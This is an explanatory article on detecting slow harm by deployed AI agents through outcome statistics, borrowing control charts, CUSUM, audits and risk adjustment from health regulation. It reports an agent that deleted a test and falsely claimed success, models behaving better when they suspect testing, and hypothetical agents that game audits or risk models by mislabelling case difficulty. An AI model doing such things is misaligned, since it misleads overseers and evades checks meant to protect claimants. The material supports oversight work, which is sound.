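# Detecting slow harm by a deployed AI agent from outcome statistics

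## Why count outcomes when each action looks harmless

Outcome monitoring means supervising work by its results. Someone records how each case turned out, compares the number of bad results with the number expected when nothing is wrong, and investigates when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Manufacturers developed the method, and hospitals and health regulators later adopted it for infections and for deaths after surgery. It can also apply to an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction, such as deciding insurance claims or changing a company's software.

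Counting outcomes is particularly suited to detecting slow, deniable harm, which is spread over many cases that could each pass for an ordinary error or bad luck. Such harm is visible only in the rate of bad outcomes. A single log entry can prove a flagrant act, such as paying a claim into a stranger's bank account or wiping a customer database, so detecting it doesn't require statistics. Health services make a similar distinction in their record-keeping. *Quality Indicators as Tools for Clinical Governance in Healthcare* (Agkavanaki, Lagiou and Bourazani, 2026) uses "sentinel indicator" for single serious events that warrant investigation every time, and "rate-based indicator" for the frequency of an event expressed as a proportion.

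Much of the current supervision of AI agents checks one action or one transcript at a time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the core approach as blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm, commonly with a second language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. This works when there is a recognisably bad action to block, but often there is only something much smaller. In one case from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a coding agent was supposed to update a set of software tests. It failed to convert one of them, deleted it, and reported the tests as converted. The agent's written reasoning mentioned the deletion, but without that, the missing test would have looked a lot like routine tidying. Zhang found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of 8,600 real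 sessions.

### Thirty files with thirty good explanations

In an invented example, a travel insurer uses an agent to decide 1,000 claims a month. The insurer learns that a refusal was wrong when an appeal overturns it. In past records, 2% of claims were wrongly refused, which would be 20 a month. This 2% is the baseline rate, the share of bad outcomes to expect when nothing is wrong. Then the agent starts refusing slightly more valid claims, and wrong refusals rise to 3%, or 30 a month.

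A conscientious manager reads all 30 files. In one, the date on a hospital receipt is smudged. In another, two experienced assessors disagree about what the clause on existing illnesses means. Every refusal has a fair explanation. About twenty of them are ordinary errors that would have happened anyway, so a file picked at random is about twice as likely to be one of those as one of the other ten. Nothing in the paperwork separates the two groups, so a more careful manager would do no better.

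The harm does show up in the count, but only over several months. An agent working normally would wrongly refuse 30 or more claims in about one month out of fifty, so one bad month proves little. After six months, the agent has made around 180 wrong refusals where the insurer expected 120. The chance that a normal agent would reach that total by luck is below one in a million, assuming that 2% is the right baseline for these claims and that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Neither assumption is safe in practice. By then, some 60 more customers than usual have had to fight for money the insurer owed them.

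### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

The insurer might not have found this out by testing the agent before it dealt with customers. In a test on 500 old claims whose right answers the insurer knew, a normal agent would get about 10 wrong in this way and the harmful one about 15. But a normal agent would also get 15 or more wrong by chance roughly one time in twelve. A larger test would reduce the effect of chance, but the agent might still behave differently when it thinks it is being tested.

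That possibility is realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that often considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but some models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, on an artificial task that offered a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the share only from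 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It does show that the gap between tested and untested behaviour can be large, and an insurer with only test results can't tell how large that gap is for its own agent. The outcomes of real claims are evidence about the agent's real work, regardless of what the agent believed about its tests.

### From the factory to the hospital

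Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories in the United States, worked out the basic statistical tool for this in the 1920s. He started from the fact that no process repeats itself exactly. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), who urged British medicine to adopt his methods, illustrate this with signatures. Five signatures by the same man all differ a little, and it would be silly to rank them or demand an explanation for the lowest. A sixth, which a colleague forged, differs for a reason that somebody could find.

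Quality engineers now call this ordinary variation common-cause variation. It is part of the process, and only changing the whole process will reduce it. Special-cause variation comes from outside the process, like the forger, and the remedy is to find the cause and remove it. To tell the two apart, Shewhart drew a control chart, which plots results around a central line at the average, with limits above and below it at three times the ordinary spread. A point beyond a limit suggests a special cause. He chose three partly for mathematical reasons and partly as a practical judgment about cost, since with tighter limits people would more often search for special causes that don't exist. Mohammed and colleagues add that in a health service with a culture of blame, a needless search can make matters worse, especially for the people closest to the failure.

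Shewhart's basic rule tests each point separately, so it detects slow harm poorly. On a monthly chart for the insurer, the upper limit would be just above 33 wrong refusals. About three months in four would stay under that limit at the raised rate of 3%, and about nineteen in twenty would at 2.5%.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds this month's small excess of bad outcomes to last month's, so a run of slightly bad months can set off an alarm that no single month would. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* gives this sensitivity to small, persistent changes as one reason CUSUM has drawn so much attention among charts for monitoring surgeons.

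Medicine borrowed these charts in scattered places at first. By 2001, according to Mohammed and colleagues, American users had applied control charts to trauma deaths and hospital infections, and several groups had tried CUSUM on deaths after surgery. In Britain two scandals gave the subject its urgency: the deaths of infants after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the murders committed by Harold Shipman, a family doctor. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, name both as driving motives for the statistical surveillance of clinical care in the UK. (In the United States the main motive for health surveillance was fear of bioterrorism after the anthrax attacks of 2001.)

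But a chart helps only if someone has the job of reading it. Mohammed and colleagues drew their charts of Bristol and Shipman from data that existed at the time of the events but led to little or no action then. England's response to this sort of failure is called clinical governance. Scally and Donaldson (1998), in *Clinical governance and the drive for quality improvement in the new NHS*, define it as a system that makes National Health Service (NHS) organisations accountable for continuously improving their care and safeguarding its standards. They modelled the term on corporate governance, which had grown out of failures in business. In their scheme, the chief executive is accountable for the quality of care, a senior clinician manages it day to day, and the board receives regular reports that matter as much as the monthly accounts. The government at the time planned to make pursuing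 quality a legal duty for every NHS organisation.

Part of the case for the change was that clinical audit, in which doctors review one another's work, had failed to detect serious clinical failures. This only partly resembles the case of the manager with the 30 files, because Scally and Donaldson also blamed patchy participation and findings that never reached the people in charge. A firm that runs an AI agent could repeat either mistake even if its chart of outcomes is sound.

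### Alarms, false alarms and delay

An alarm occurs when a statistic crosses a threshold that someone fixed in advance. Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can make almost any record look alarming or innocent. Spiegelhalter and colleagues distinguish informal monitoring, which means looking at several plots of the same series and using judgment, from formal monitoring, which needs a rule, written beforehand, for when to sound the alarm.

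A false alarm is a crossing that happens when nothing is wrong. With enough units under observation, false alarms are certain. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared the yearly change in rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, across 168 English hospital trusts, 16 trusts fell outside the limits, and chance alone would have put about 8 there. The plot does not show which of the 16 were there by chance. The English regulator eventually monitored more than 200,000 indicators of excess mortality at once, which made false alarms a substantial problem.

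Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of the harm and the alarm. If the insurer's alarm sounds at the end of the fourth bad month, the delay is four months, or 4,000 claims, with about 40 extra wrong refusals in that time. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. No threshold eliminates both, so the right one depends on how bad a month of harm is compared with a wasted investigation.

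False alarms are tolerable as long as people treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. The English regulator screened trusts using outcomes and many other kinds of data. It sent inspectors to the trusts it marked as high-risk, and to a random sample of the others as a check. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that in 2006 inspectors overturned 26% of the claims to meet a standard that they checked at high-risk trusts, and 13% at the randomly chosen ones. The screening thus doubled the chance of finding a problem, but inspectors still upheld most of the claims they checked at high-risk trusts.

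### Is the rate raised, what raised it, and was it intended?

People who hear an alarm tend to confuse three questions: whether the rate of bad outcomes is really higher than it should be, what raised it if so, and whether anyone intended the harm. Outcome statistics provide direct evidence only about the first.

Finding the cause takes other evidence. For a hospital with too many deaths, Mohammed and colleagues would check the data collection first, then the mix of patients, then the facilities and the quality of care. The insurer could work through a similar list. A new online form may have made appeals easier, so that more of the agent's usual errors were discovered. A storm may have led to many claims with bad paperwork, or an update may have broken the software that reads receipts. Each of these would raise the count of wrong refusals even if the agent decided claims exactly as before.

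Inferring intent from outcomes is even harder. After Shipman's conviction, some commentators argued that the case had nothing to do with the quality of medical care, since Shipman was a murderer who happened to practise medicine. Mohammed and colleagues reply that in Shewhart's approach murder is "just one of an infinite number of special causes." That seems right, but it also means the approach can't establish intent, because a chart of deaths can look the same whether the cause is a poisoner or a contaminated drug. With an AI agent, it is less clear what would even count as intent. Thirty wrong refusals a month could come from an agent that pursues the harm as a goal, or from one whose training rewarded low payouts and left it a little too ready to refuse.

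The insurer can suspend the agent without knowing whether the cause is a badly chosen training reward or a hidden goal. It has to find out before deciding what to do next, because the two need different repairs, and a hidden goal would also cast doubt on the agent's other work.

To build a monitor, the operator first chooses an outcome to count, one that the records capture reliably and that matters to the people affected. The operator then estimates how many bad outcomes to expect given the difficulty of the cases, since every later calculation depends on this estimate. Next, the operator picks a rule for adding up the evidence as cases arrive and sets the alarm threshold before looking at the agent's results. The operator should also decide, before the first alarm, who will investigate and who has the authority to stop the agent during the investigation.

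## Choosing the outcome, the unit of monitoring and the record

A hypothetical government agency uses an AI agent to decide 1,000 benefit claims a day. When the agent is working normally, 1% of its decisions are wrong, so about ten people a day receive too little money or too much. Auditors recheck 100 randomly chosen decisions each day. Before the agency can calculate whether the error rate has risen, it has to decide what counts as a bad outcome, which cases to group together, and whose account of each case's outcome to rely on.

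### Rare and serious, or frequent and mild

The agency could count evictions among people whose claims the agent refused. Evictions matter, and the courts record them, not the agent, but they are rare. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing that a rate has doubled, using a threshold that normal work would cross by chance one time in forty, the agency needs enough cases to expect about a dozen bad outcomes at the normal rate. That number is almost the same for common and rare outcomes. Reaching it takes 1,200 cases if the normal rate is 1%, but 120,000, or nearly six months of the agency's work, if the rate is one in 10,000.

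For this reason, most attempts to judge individual surgeons by their patients' deaths fail. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely the published British figures were to reveal a bad surgeon. After colon cancer surgery, 3% of patients died within 90 days, and the median surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years. A surgeon with three times the usual death rate had about a one-in-five chance of being detected. In thyroid surgery, where 0.08% of patients died, a surgeon would probably not do enough operations in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting five times the usual rate. All but one of the surgeons in the six kinds of surgery had acceptable figures, but this is weak evidence of their competence because the figures were so unlikely to reveal a bad surgeon. Harrison and colleagues advise judging individuals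 on meaningful outcomes that happen often, and analysing rare ones mainly by hospital.

The agency could monitor any of several frequent outcomes, such as complaints, successful appeals and decisions that a supervisor overrides, but each depends on what people do as well as on what the agent does. Complaints go up when complaining gets easier. A supervisor who has come to trust the agent overrides it less, however many errors it makes. Some people with grounds to appeal don't bother, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. The agent also writes the refusal letters, and a letter that makes the decision sound final will reduce appeals without making the decisions more accurate.

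So the agency counts wrong decisions, as judged by an experienced caseworker who rereads the file without seeing the agent's answer. At 1% of decisions, these errors are frequent enough to count, the verdict can arrive within days, and the agent has no part in writing it. But the caseworker works from the same file, and so may not notice that the agent never asked for a document that would have changed the decision. The caseworker should also record whether each error was a valid claim refused or an invalid claim paid. An agent that began to refuse more valid claims and pay fewer invalid ones could hurt many people while the overall error rate stayed at 1%.

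Evictions still belong on a separate list, as sentinel indicators.

### What a doctor's death count can reveal

How much a count can reveal depends on how many people stand behind it. In February 2000, just after a jury convicted Harold Shipman of 15 murders, Frankel, Sterne and Davey Smith (2000), in *Mortality variations as a measure of general practitioner performance*, asked whether routine monitoring of deaths would expose a doctor like him. A British family doctor has a list of registered patients, and about 1.1% of the population died each year. Frankel and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, which describes how a count of independent, fairly rare events varies around its average. A practice stood out if the 99% confidence interval around its yearly count lay wholly above the national rate. By luck alone, a normal practice would stand out in this way about once in 200 years.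 Their rule works out as follows:

| Patients on the list | Deaths expected in a year | Deaths needed to stand out | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,866 (the English average per doctor in 1998) | 20.5 | 34 | 66% |
| 3,600 (Shipman's practice) | 39.6 | 58 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 110 | 139 | 26% |

Shipman's list therefore left room for about 18 extra deaths a year. The murders he was convicted of averaged about five a year, and even a high estimate at the time, 175 murders over more than a decade, fits within that margin.

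A longer patient list makes it possible to detect a smaller percentage rise in deaths, but it also lets more extra deaths go unnoticed. About 12 could pass unnoticed on the average doctor's list, and 28 on a list of 10,000. The longer list is better if the cause affects every patient, as a contaminated vaccine would, but if the cause is one doctor in a group practice, the colleagues' patients only add noise. This became a practical problem in 2004, when Britain moved patient registration from the doctor to the practice.

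Frankel and colleagues concluded that monitoring would have done little to expose Shipman and would produce a "statistical cacophony of false positive suspicion." With some 9,000 practices in England, about 45 a year would exceed the threshold by chance, and differences in age, poverty and the number of nursing homes would add many more. The prediction of false positives is hard to dispute, but the claim that monitoring would have done little to expose Shipman depends on testing each year separately. Five extra deaths a year for ten years would bring a patient list of Shipman's size to 446 deaths where 396 were expected. If 1.1% were the right annual death rate for those patients, chance would produce a total that high less than one time in a hundred. Frankel and colleagues do concede that repeated high counts could receive extra attention.

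### One office, one version or every copy

Outcomes can be tracked for each doctor, but an AI agent has no obvious equivalent unit. A single copy may handle one claim and then stop, which leaves no series of outcomes to add up. The practical units are larger: one customer's deployment, one model version, or every copy in use. Pooling results is easier to justify for copies of an agent than for doctors, whose habits differ. Copies of one model with the same instructions and tools share the same tendencies, so an error by one is evidence about the rest. The driverless-car company Waymo similarly adds up crashes across its whole fleet.

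Pooling still dilutes local harm. Suppose the agency has ten offices that each handle 100 claims a day, and the auditors check ten a day from each. At the usual error rate of 1%, they should find about two errors per office over 20 working days, and 20 in all. If the rate in one office rises to 5%, perhaps because its scanner cuts off the bottom of each page, they will find about ten errors there. A normal office would have at least that many in only about one in 20,000 such periods. But the pooled count will be about 28, and chance alone would produce a count at least that high about one time in twenty. If instead the rate doubles everywhere, each office will have about four errors, which is unremarkable, but the pooled count will be about 40, again roughly a one-in-20,000 event. The agency therefore needs both the pooled count and the office counts, although monitoring more counts will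 produce more false alarms.

Mortality monitoring in English hospitals uses a fine division of this kind. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Imperial College's monitoring system has produced monthly alerts since 2007 on 122 diagnoses and procedures for every acute non-specialist hospital trust. Its unit is therefore something like "hip fractures at this trust". Soon after the system started, it was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

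Even a single model version can be too coarse a unit for monitoring an AI agent, because the product around the model can also change. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three such changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added an instruction to be brief, which made the code worse. Each change affected a different slice of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the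 problems.

A count by model version would have mixed affected and unaffected sessions. The operator can easily remedy this by storing the model version, settings, instructions, customer and date with every case, so that an investigator can regroup the cases later. A pattern found in a grouping chosen after seeing the data should be followed up as a lead but shouldn't count as an alarm.

### Copies that err together

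The one-in-20,000 figures assume that one error doesn't make another more likely. Copies of a model put that assumption under strain. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to the same 50 questions. The correlation between the errors of any two copies was about 0.70, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. They convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

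effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 count as about 1.4 independent copies. Forty copies were no more accurate than one. Models from different families did better, with a correlation of about 0.40.

The agency's copies decide different claims, so the figure of 0.70 does not apply to them directly. Their errors cluster because many claims share a form, a rule or a type of evidence that the model misreads. By the same formula, if audited claims come in groups of 20 that share a form, and errors within a group have a correlation of only 0.05, each group carries about as much information as ten independent claims. The counts will vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, and a threshold that ignores this will produce too many false alarms.

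Some of the correlation may come from variation in difficulty rather than from the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their accuracy implies, even without any meaningful dependence between them. The distinction is useful for a monitor because the agency can adjust for difficulty that it can measure beforehand, but not for a shared flaw that nobody has found.

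### Random audit

The coding agent that deleted a test reported it as converted, so its record showed nothing wrong. An agent's account of a case can help an investigator, but it can't serve as the outcome. The agency also can't wait for claimants to report errors, for the same reasons that appeals are a poor count of them. It needs somebody to check decisions that nobody has complained about.

The 100 daily audits do this if the selection is random. A program that the agent cannot access should draw the sample after the decisions are final, because an agent able to identify the sampled claims in advance could handle only those carefully. Each decision then has a one-in-ten chance of selection, so ten times the number of errors the auditors find is an estimate of the total number of errors.

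If the error rate doubled to 2% and stayed there for 12 working days, the auditors would find about 24 errors instead of the expected 12. The 12 extra errors correspond to about 120 extra wrong decisions across all claims. The agency can correct the 24 cases the auditors found, but roughly 216 other people have wrong decisions, and it doesn't know who they are. With 24 errors in the sample, the total number of wrong decisions could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 350.

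Sampling also slows detection. If auditors read every file, the agency would reach its dozen expected errors in a little more than a day instead of 12 days. But each audit takes half an hour, so even 100 audits a day take 50 hours, enough to occupy about seven caseworkers.

Claims can have different chances of being audited, as long as the agency knows those chances. It might audit one in five disability claims, where errors do the most damage, and one in 20 of the rest. Each error found in a disability claim then counts as five, and each error found in another claim counts as 20. If auditors instead pick the files that look suspicious, the agency can't treat the share of errors among those files as the overall error rate. Random audits are a poor way to find very rare events. If one claim in 10,000 ends in disaster, a one-in-ten audit will include such a claim about once in 100 working days.

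Some operators have less freedom to read the record than the agency does. Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes an earlier account of quality problems in which Anthropic explained that its privacy controls limit how and when its engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not reported as feedback. These controls protect users, but the conversations engineers can read most freely are the ones somebody chose to report, which are not a random sample. An operator that restricts its access in this way has to agree in advance on who may audit the record and on what terms.

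### Verdicts that arrive late

Statisticians call the verdict on a case its label. Labels often come late, which delays detection by the same amount. If the agency's auditors take three weeks to finish a file, the monitor cannot raise an alarm in the first three weeks of harm. A doubled error rate would produce 150 extra wrong decisions in that time.

Late labels also make recent work look better than it is. In the figures that Harrison and colleagues used, 2.4% of patients had died within 30 days of surgery for cancer of the oesophagus or stomach, and 4.5% within 90 days. A chart comparing last month's patients with last year's would show a false improvement, because some deaths among last month's patients would not have happened yet. Grouping cases by the date of the operation or decision, and giving every case the same length of follow-up before counting it, avoids this error.

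How long to wait for each outcome depends on how often cases arrive. A surgeon who does a dozen such operations a year needs many years to build up a useful count, so waiting another 60 days adds little delay and captures nearly twice as many deaths. An agency with 1,000 claims a day builds up a useful count quickly, so a 60-day wait would be most of the delay in detecting harm.

Checking only a small share of cases also delays detection. In an example from Cao (2026), *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, a monitor checks one case in 100, so if the harm starts just after a check, 99 cases go by before the next. Cao proved that no rule that chooses its checks only from the results of earlier checks can avoid this delay. To a first approximation, such a rule's worst-case delay is at least the time needed to gather the evidence plus 1/b cases, where b is the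 share of cases it checks in normal times. Checking one claim in ten adds only ten claims to the agency's delay, but checking one in 1,000 would add a day.

The claims can shorten the wait, since the agency sees them without an audit. If they start to look different, for example because many more come from self-employed people, the agency can immediately audit more of them. It shouldn't raise an alarm for that reason alone, because the error rate may not have risen. Cao tested a model built on survey data from California. Data from Washington, DC and from South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, yet the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses changed inputs only to trigger more checking, and bases every alarm on labels. With this method, a harmless change can make the monitor request nearly every label, and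 the agency still needs routine audits to catch harm that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Machine-made labels with a human correction

A second AI model could read the 900 claims that the auditors don't, at little cost, but some of its verdicts will be wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a model's verdicts without carrying over its errors by comparing the model's verdicts with people's on the cases that both have labelled.

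Over ten days the agency decides 10,000 claims, and auditors read 1,000 of them. Suppose the machine judge marks 3.0% of the unaudited claims as wrong. On the audited claims it marks 2.8% as wrong, while the auditors find 2.0%. The judge overstates the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2%. If the audited claims are chosen at random, this estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate more precise than the human audit alone, because the gap between judge and auditor varies less from sample to sample than the error rate does. The full method weights the machine labels by their past agreement with the auditors, so a useless judge gets almost no weight.

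In a test, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, using one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the model's average error since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor with only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. With machine labels added, the alarm came at about step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest judge, GPT-4.1. The strongest judge therefore cut the delay after step 280 by about a third, which is useful but doesn't replace the auditors.

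Dropping the auditors would be risky, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. A machine judge therefore passes many errors that it would have made itself, and it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. Using a judge from another company helps only somewhat, because the study also found highly correlated errors among the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

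If the agency's agent starts to misread a rule that the judge also misreads, the judge's error count for the unaudited claims will not rise. The auditors will find more errors in their sample, which will increase the correction and raise the estimate, but no sooner than if there were no judge. An agency that measured the correction only once, at launch, and then stopped auditing would see no rise.

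## Estimating how many bad outcomes to expect

The agency's 1% error rate is an average over claims of very different difficulty. Suppose that on an ordinary day 600 of its 1,000 claims are simple, with a 0.2% chance of a wrong decision, and 400 are complicated, with a 2.2% chance. That makes 1.2 + 8.8 = 10 expected errors. If a large employer closes and the proportions reverse, the expected number rises to 14, even though the agent handles each kind of claim as well as before. A monitor with a baseline of 10 would eventually raise a false alarm, and after a shift towards simple claims it could miss a real deterioration.

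Risk adjustment accounts for the difficulty of the cases a unit handles, called its case mix, by replacing the single baseline rate with an expected risk for each case. The operator fits a statistical model that relates the outcomes of past cases to facts known beforehand. The model then estimates the risk of each new case, and the sum of these risks is the expected number of bad outcomes.

The NHS estimates how many deaths to expect at most hospital trusts in England. *SHMI statistical model data* (2025) lists 144 models, one for each group of diagnoses, based on factors such as the patient's age, sex, other illnesses and method of admission. In an example from *Stafford Hospital*, an article in the statistics magazine *Significance*, an otherwise healthy man over 90 who arrives as an emergency with a stroke has about a 30% risk of dying in hospital or within 30 days of leaving. A hundred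 such men add about 30 to the trust's expected deaths. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026, 11 of 118 trusts had more deaths than expected, 8 had fewer, and 99 were within the expected range. The NHS treats a high result as a "smoke alarm" and warns that the gap between actual and expected deaths is not a count of avoidable deaths.

### A risk for each heart patient

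*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) used the records of 6,994 operations at one British heart surgery centre between 1992 and 1998. Within 30 days of surgery, 461 patients (6.6%) died. Nobody had formally monitored the centre during those years. The researchers fitted their model to the 2,218 operations of the first two years, then calculated what a monitor would have shown from 1994 onwards.

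Their model needs only one fact about a patient, the Parsonnet score, which surgeons calculate before the operation from age, sex, diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney function and other risk factors. The model is a logistic regression, which works with the odds of death, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

The paper prints the coefficient as 0.77, but only 0.077 reproduces the risks it reports. At that value, each extra point multiplies the odds of death by 1.08, so nine points double them. The risk of death is 2.5% for a patient with a score of 0, about 10.5% at 20 points, and 86% at 71, the highest score in the data.

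Two surgeons could each operate on 100 patients and lose six. If the first surgeon's patients all score 0, the model predicts 2.5 deaths, so six is more than twice the predicted number. If the second surgeon's patients all score 20, the model predicts 10.5 deaths, so six is a good result.

### Trainees with easy patients

Only 2.5% of the patients treated by the centre's trainee surgeons died. Steiner and colleagues first drew a CUSUM that assumed every patient had the same risk of dying, and the trainees' CUSUM crossed the limit for unusually good results around March 1995. Chance alone would produce a crossing only once in about 9,600 operations on average, so the centre would have had good reason to look for an explanation, and other surgeons might have started copying the trainees' methods.

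But the trainees operated only on fairly simple cases. When Steiner and colleagues redrew the chart with a separate risk for each patient, the trainees no longer crossed the limit. They were doing as well as expected for such patients, but not better. An experienced surgeon with harder cases had crossed the limit for bad results just before the end of 1994 on the unadjusted chart, but no longer crossed it after the adjustment.

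Both conclusions depend on how well the model estimates risk. To test this, Steiner and colleagues refitted it 1,000 times, each time to a random resample of the patients from the first two years. The trainees stayed inside the limits even under the extreme refitted models. The experienced surgeon briefly crossed the upper limit under the least favourable ones, so the conclusion about that surgeon is slightly less certain.

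The trainees performed "as well as expected" in the sense that they had fewer deaths than the model predicted, but not enough fewer to cross the limit. The predicted death rate must have been above 2.5%, because that is the lowest risk the model can give and 78% of the trainees' patients scored above zero. One possible reason for the lower number of deaths is that a consultant took over when an operation ran into serious difficulties, and those cases were then recorded under the consultant's name.

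An AI agent that passes a claim to a caseworker when it gets stuck would have the same advantage. The agency can remove this advantage by attributing every claim to whoever received it first, even if someone else finished it.

### Facts that the agent cannot touch

The agency could build a similar model from audited claims. HQIP's UK guidance, *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), recommends adjusting for accepted risk factors that are available before care starts. For a benefit claim, these might include the type of benefit, the number of income sources, and whether the claimant is self-employed.

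HQIP (the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership) also asks for two checks on the model. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that about 2% of the claims with a predicted risk of 2% should turn out wrong. The second is discrimination, the model's ability to separate risky cases from safe ones. A common measure of discrimination is how often a case that went badly had a higher predicted risk than a case that went well. A model that does no better than chance scores 50%. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, report 77% for a model of deaths after heart surgery in England and Wales.

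Calibration matters even for cases that almost never go wrong. Some English trusts began recording same-day emergency patients in a different dataset, which removed them from the mortality indicator. *SHMI data* (2023) reports that the ratio of actual to expected deaths generally rose at these trusts. Hardly any of these patients would have died, so removing them left the number of deaths about the same, but it lowered the expected number because each patient had carried a small predicted risk.

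The agency could cause the same problem by moving simple claims to an online form. Suppose 400 simple claims a day have a predicted error rate of 0.3% but an actual error rate of 0.05%. Moving them removes 1.2 expected errors a day but only 0.2 actual ones. If the agency had 10 of each a day before, it now has 9.8 actual errors against 8.8 expected, an apparent excess of 11% even though the agent hasn't changed.

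The model has to exclude anything the agent produces, including its stated confidence, the length of its reasoning, the number of documents it requested and any difficulty label it attached. If the agent labels 100 simple claims a day as complicated, the expected number of errors goes up by two, which hides two extra wrong decisions a day. Steiner and colleagues note that the Parsonnet score similarly leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries because surgeons could exaggerate both, knowingly or not. If the agency wants a difficulty rating, it should get one from someone else or from a separate model that reads the claim before the agent does.

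The agent can also influence facts that seem to be only about the claimant, such as whether they have been refused before. If it wrongly refuses someone in March and they apply again in April, the earlier refusal may well predict another wrong decision. But adjusting for that refusal would treat the effects of the agent's first error as part of the claimant's natural risk. The safest facts to adjust for are those that were true before the agent first dealt with the person.

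Adjusting for language or customer type can hide long-standing harm to one group. Suppose the agent has always made errors in 3% of claims written in Polish. A model fitted to the agent's own record will predict a 3% error rate for those claims, so Polish speakers will go on getting worse service without an alarm. HQIP similarly warns that adjusting for poverty or ethnicity can mask established inequalities. The agency could instead estimate the effect of language from claims that experienced caseworkers decided. It should also keep a separate count for each large language group.

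The hour of a claim is easy to record, but medical evidence on timing shows why adjusting for it is risky. *Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions* (Sun, Girling and colleagues, 2018) attributes the higher death rate among weekend admissions at one English trust to more severe illness. *Linking the severity of illness and the weekend effect* reports that patients who arrived on weekend evenings still had a higher death rate after adjustment for urgency and other illnesses. Claims filed at night might be harder, in which case the hour is a fair stand-in for unmeasured difficulty. But if a database that the agent relies on is often down at night, adjusting for the hour would hide the fault. It is better to measure difficulty directly and use the hour only in the investigation.

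### Variation that the model cannot explain

No list of risk factors captures case mix completely. Two claims can look identical in the data even though one claimant's employer kept chaotic payroll records. If such claims cluster in certain offices, results will vary between offices more than chance and the measured case mix explain. This excess variation is called overdispersion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give other possible causes, including local policy and real differences in the quality of care.

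To estimate overdispersion, the agency can calculate how far each office is from its expected count:

z = (O − E) / √E

Here O is the number of errors that auditors found and E is the number expected. If O is a Poisson count, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of √E, and z² should average about 1. The average of z² across the offices is the overdispersion factor, φ (phi). If φ is above 1, the agency widens its limits by a factor of √φ.

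One bad office can distort this calculation. Suppose that over 100 working days the auditors check 1,000 decisions from each of the ten offices, with 10 errors expected per office. Nine offices have 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 errors, and the tenth has 26. The tenth office's z is 5.1, far outside limits set at three times the ordinary spread. But that score also raises φ to 3.2, and the correction then reduces the office's z to about 2.8, which is inside the limits.

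A standard remedy is Winsorising, which replaces the most extreme scores with less extreme values before averaging. If the agency does this to the highest and lowest of the ten scores, φ drops to about 0.7, so there is no excess variation to allow for and the tenth office stands out again. Another solution, which Pavlou and colleagues suggest, is to decide how much variation is tolerable and publish that figure before the analysis.

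The correction can be large. Pavlou and colleagues studied 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals and found an overdispersion factor of 4.39, which makes the limits about twice as wide. Several hospitals fell outside the uncorrected limits, but only two fell outside the corrected ones, one for high mortality and one for low.

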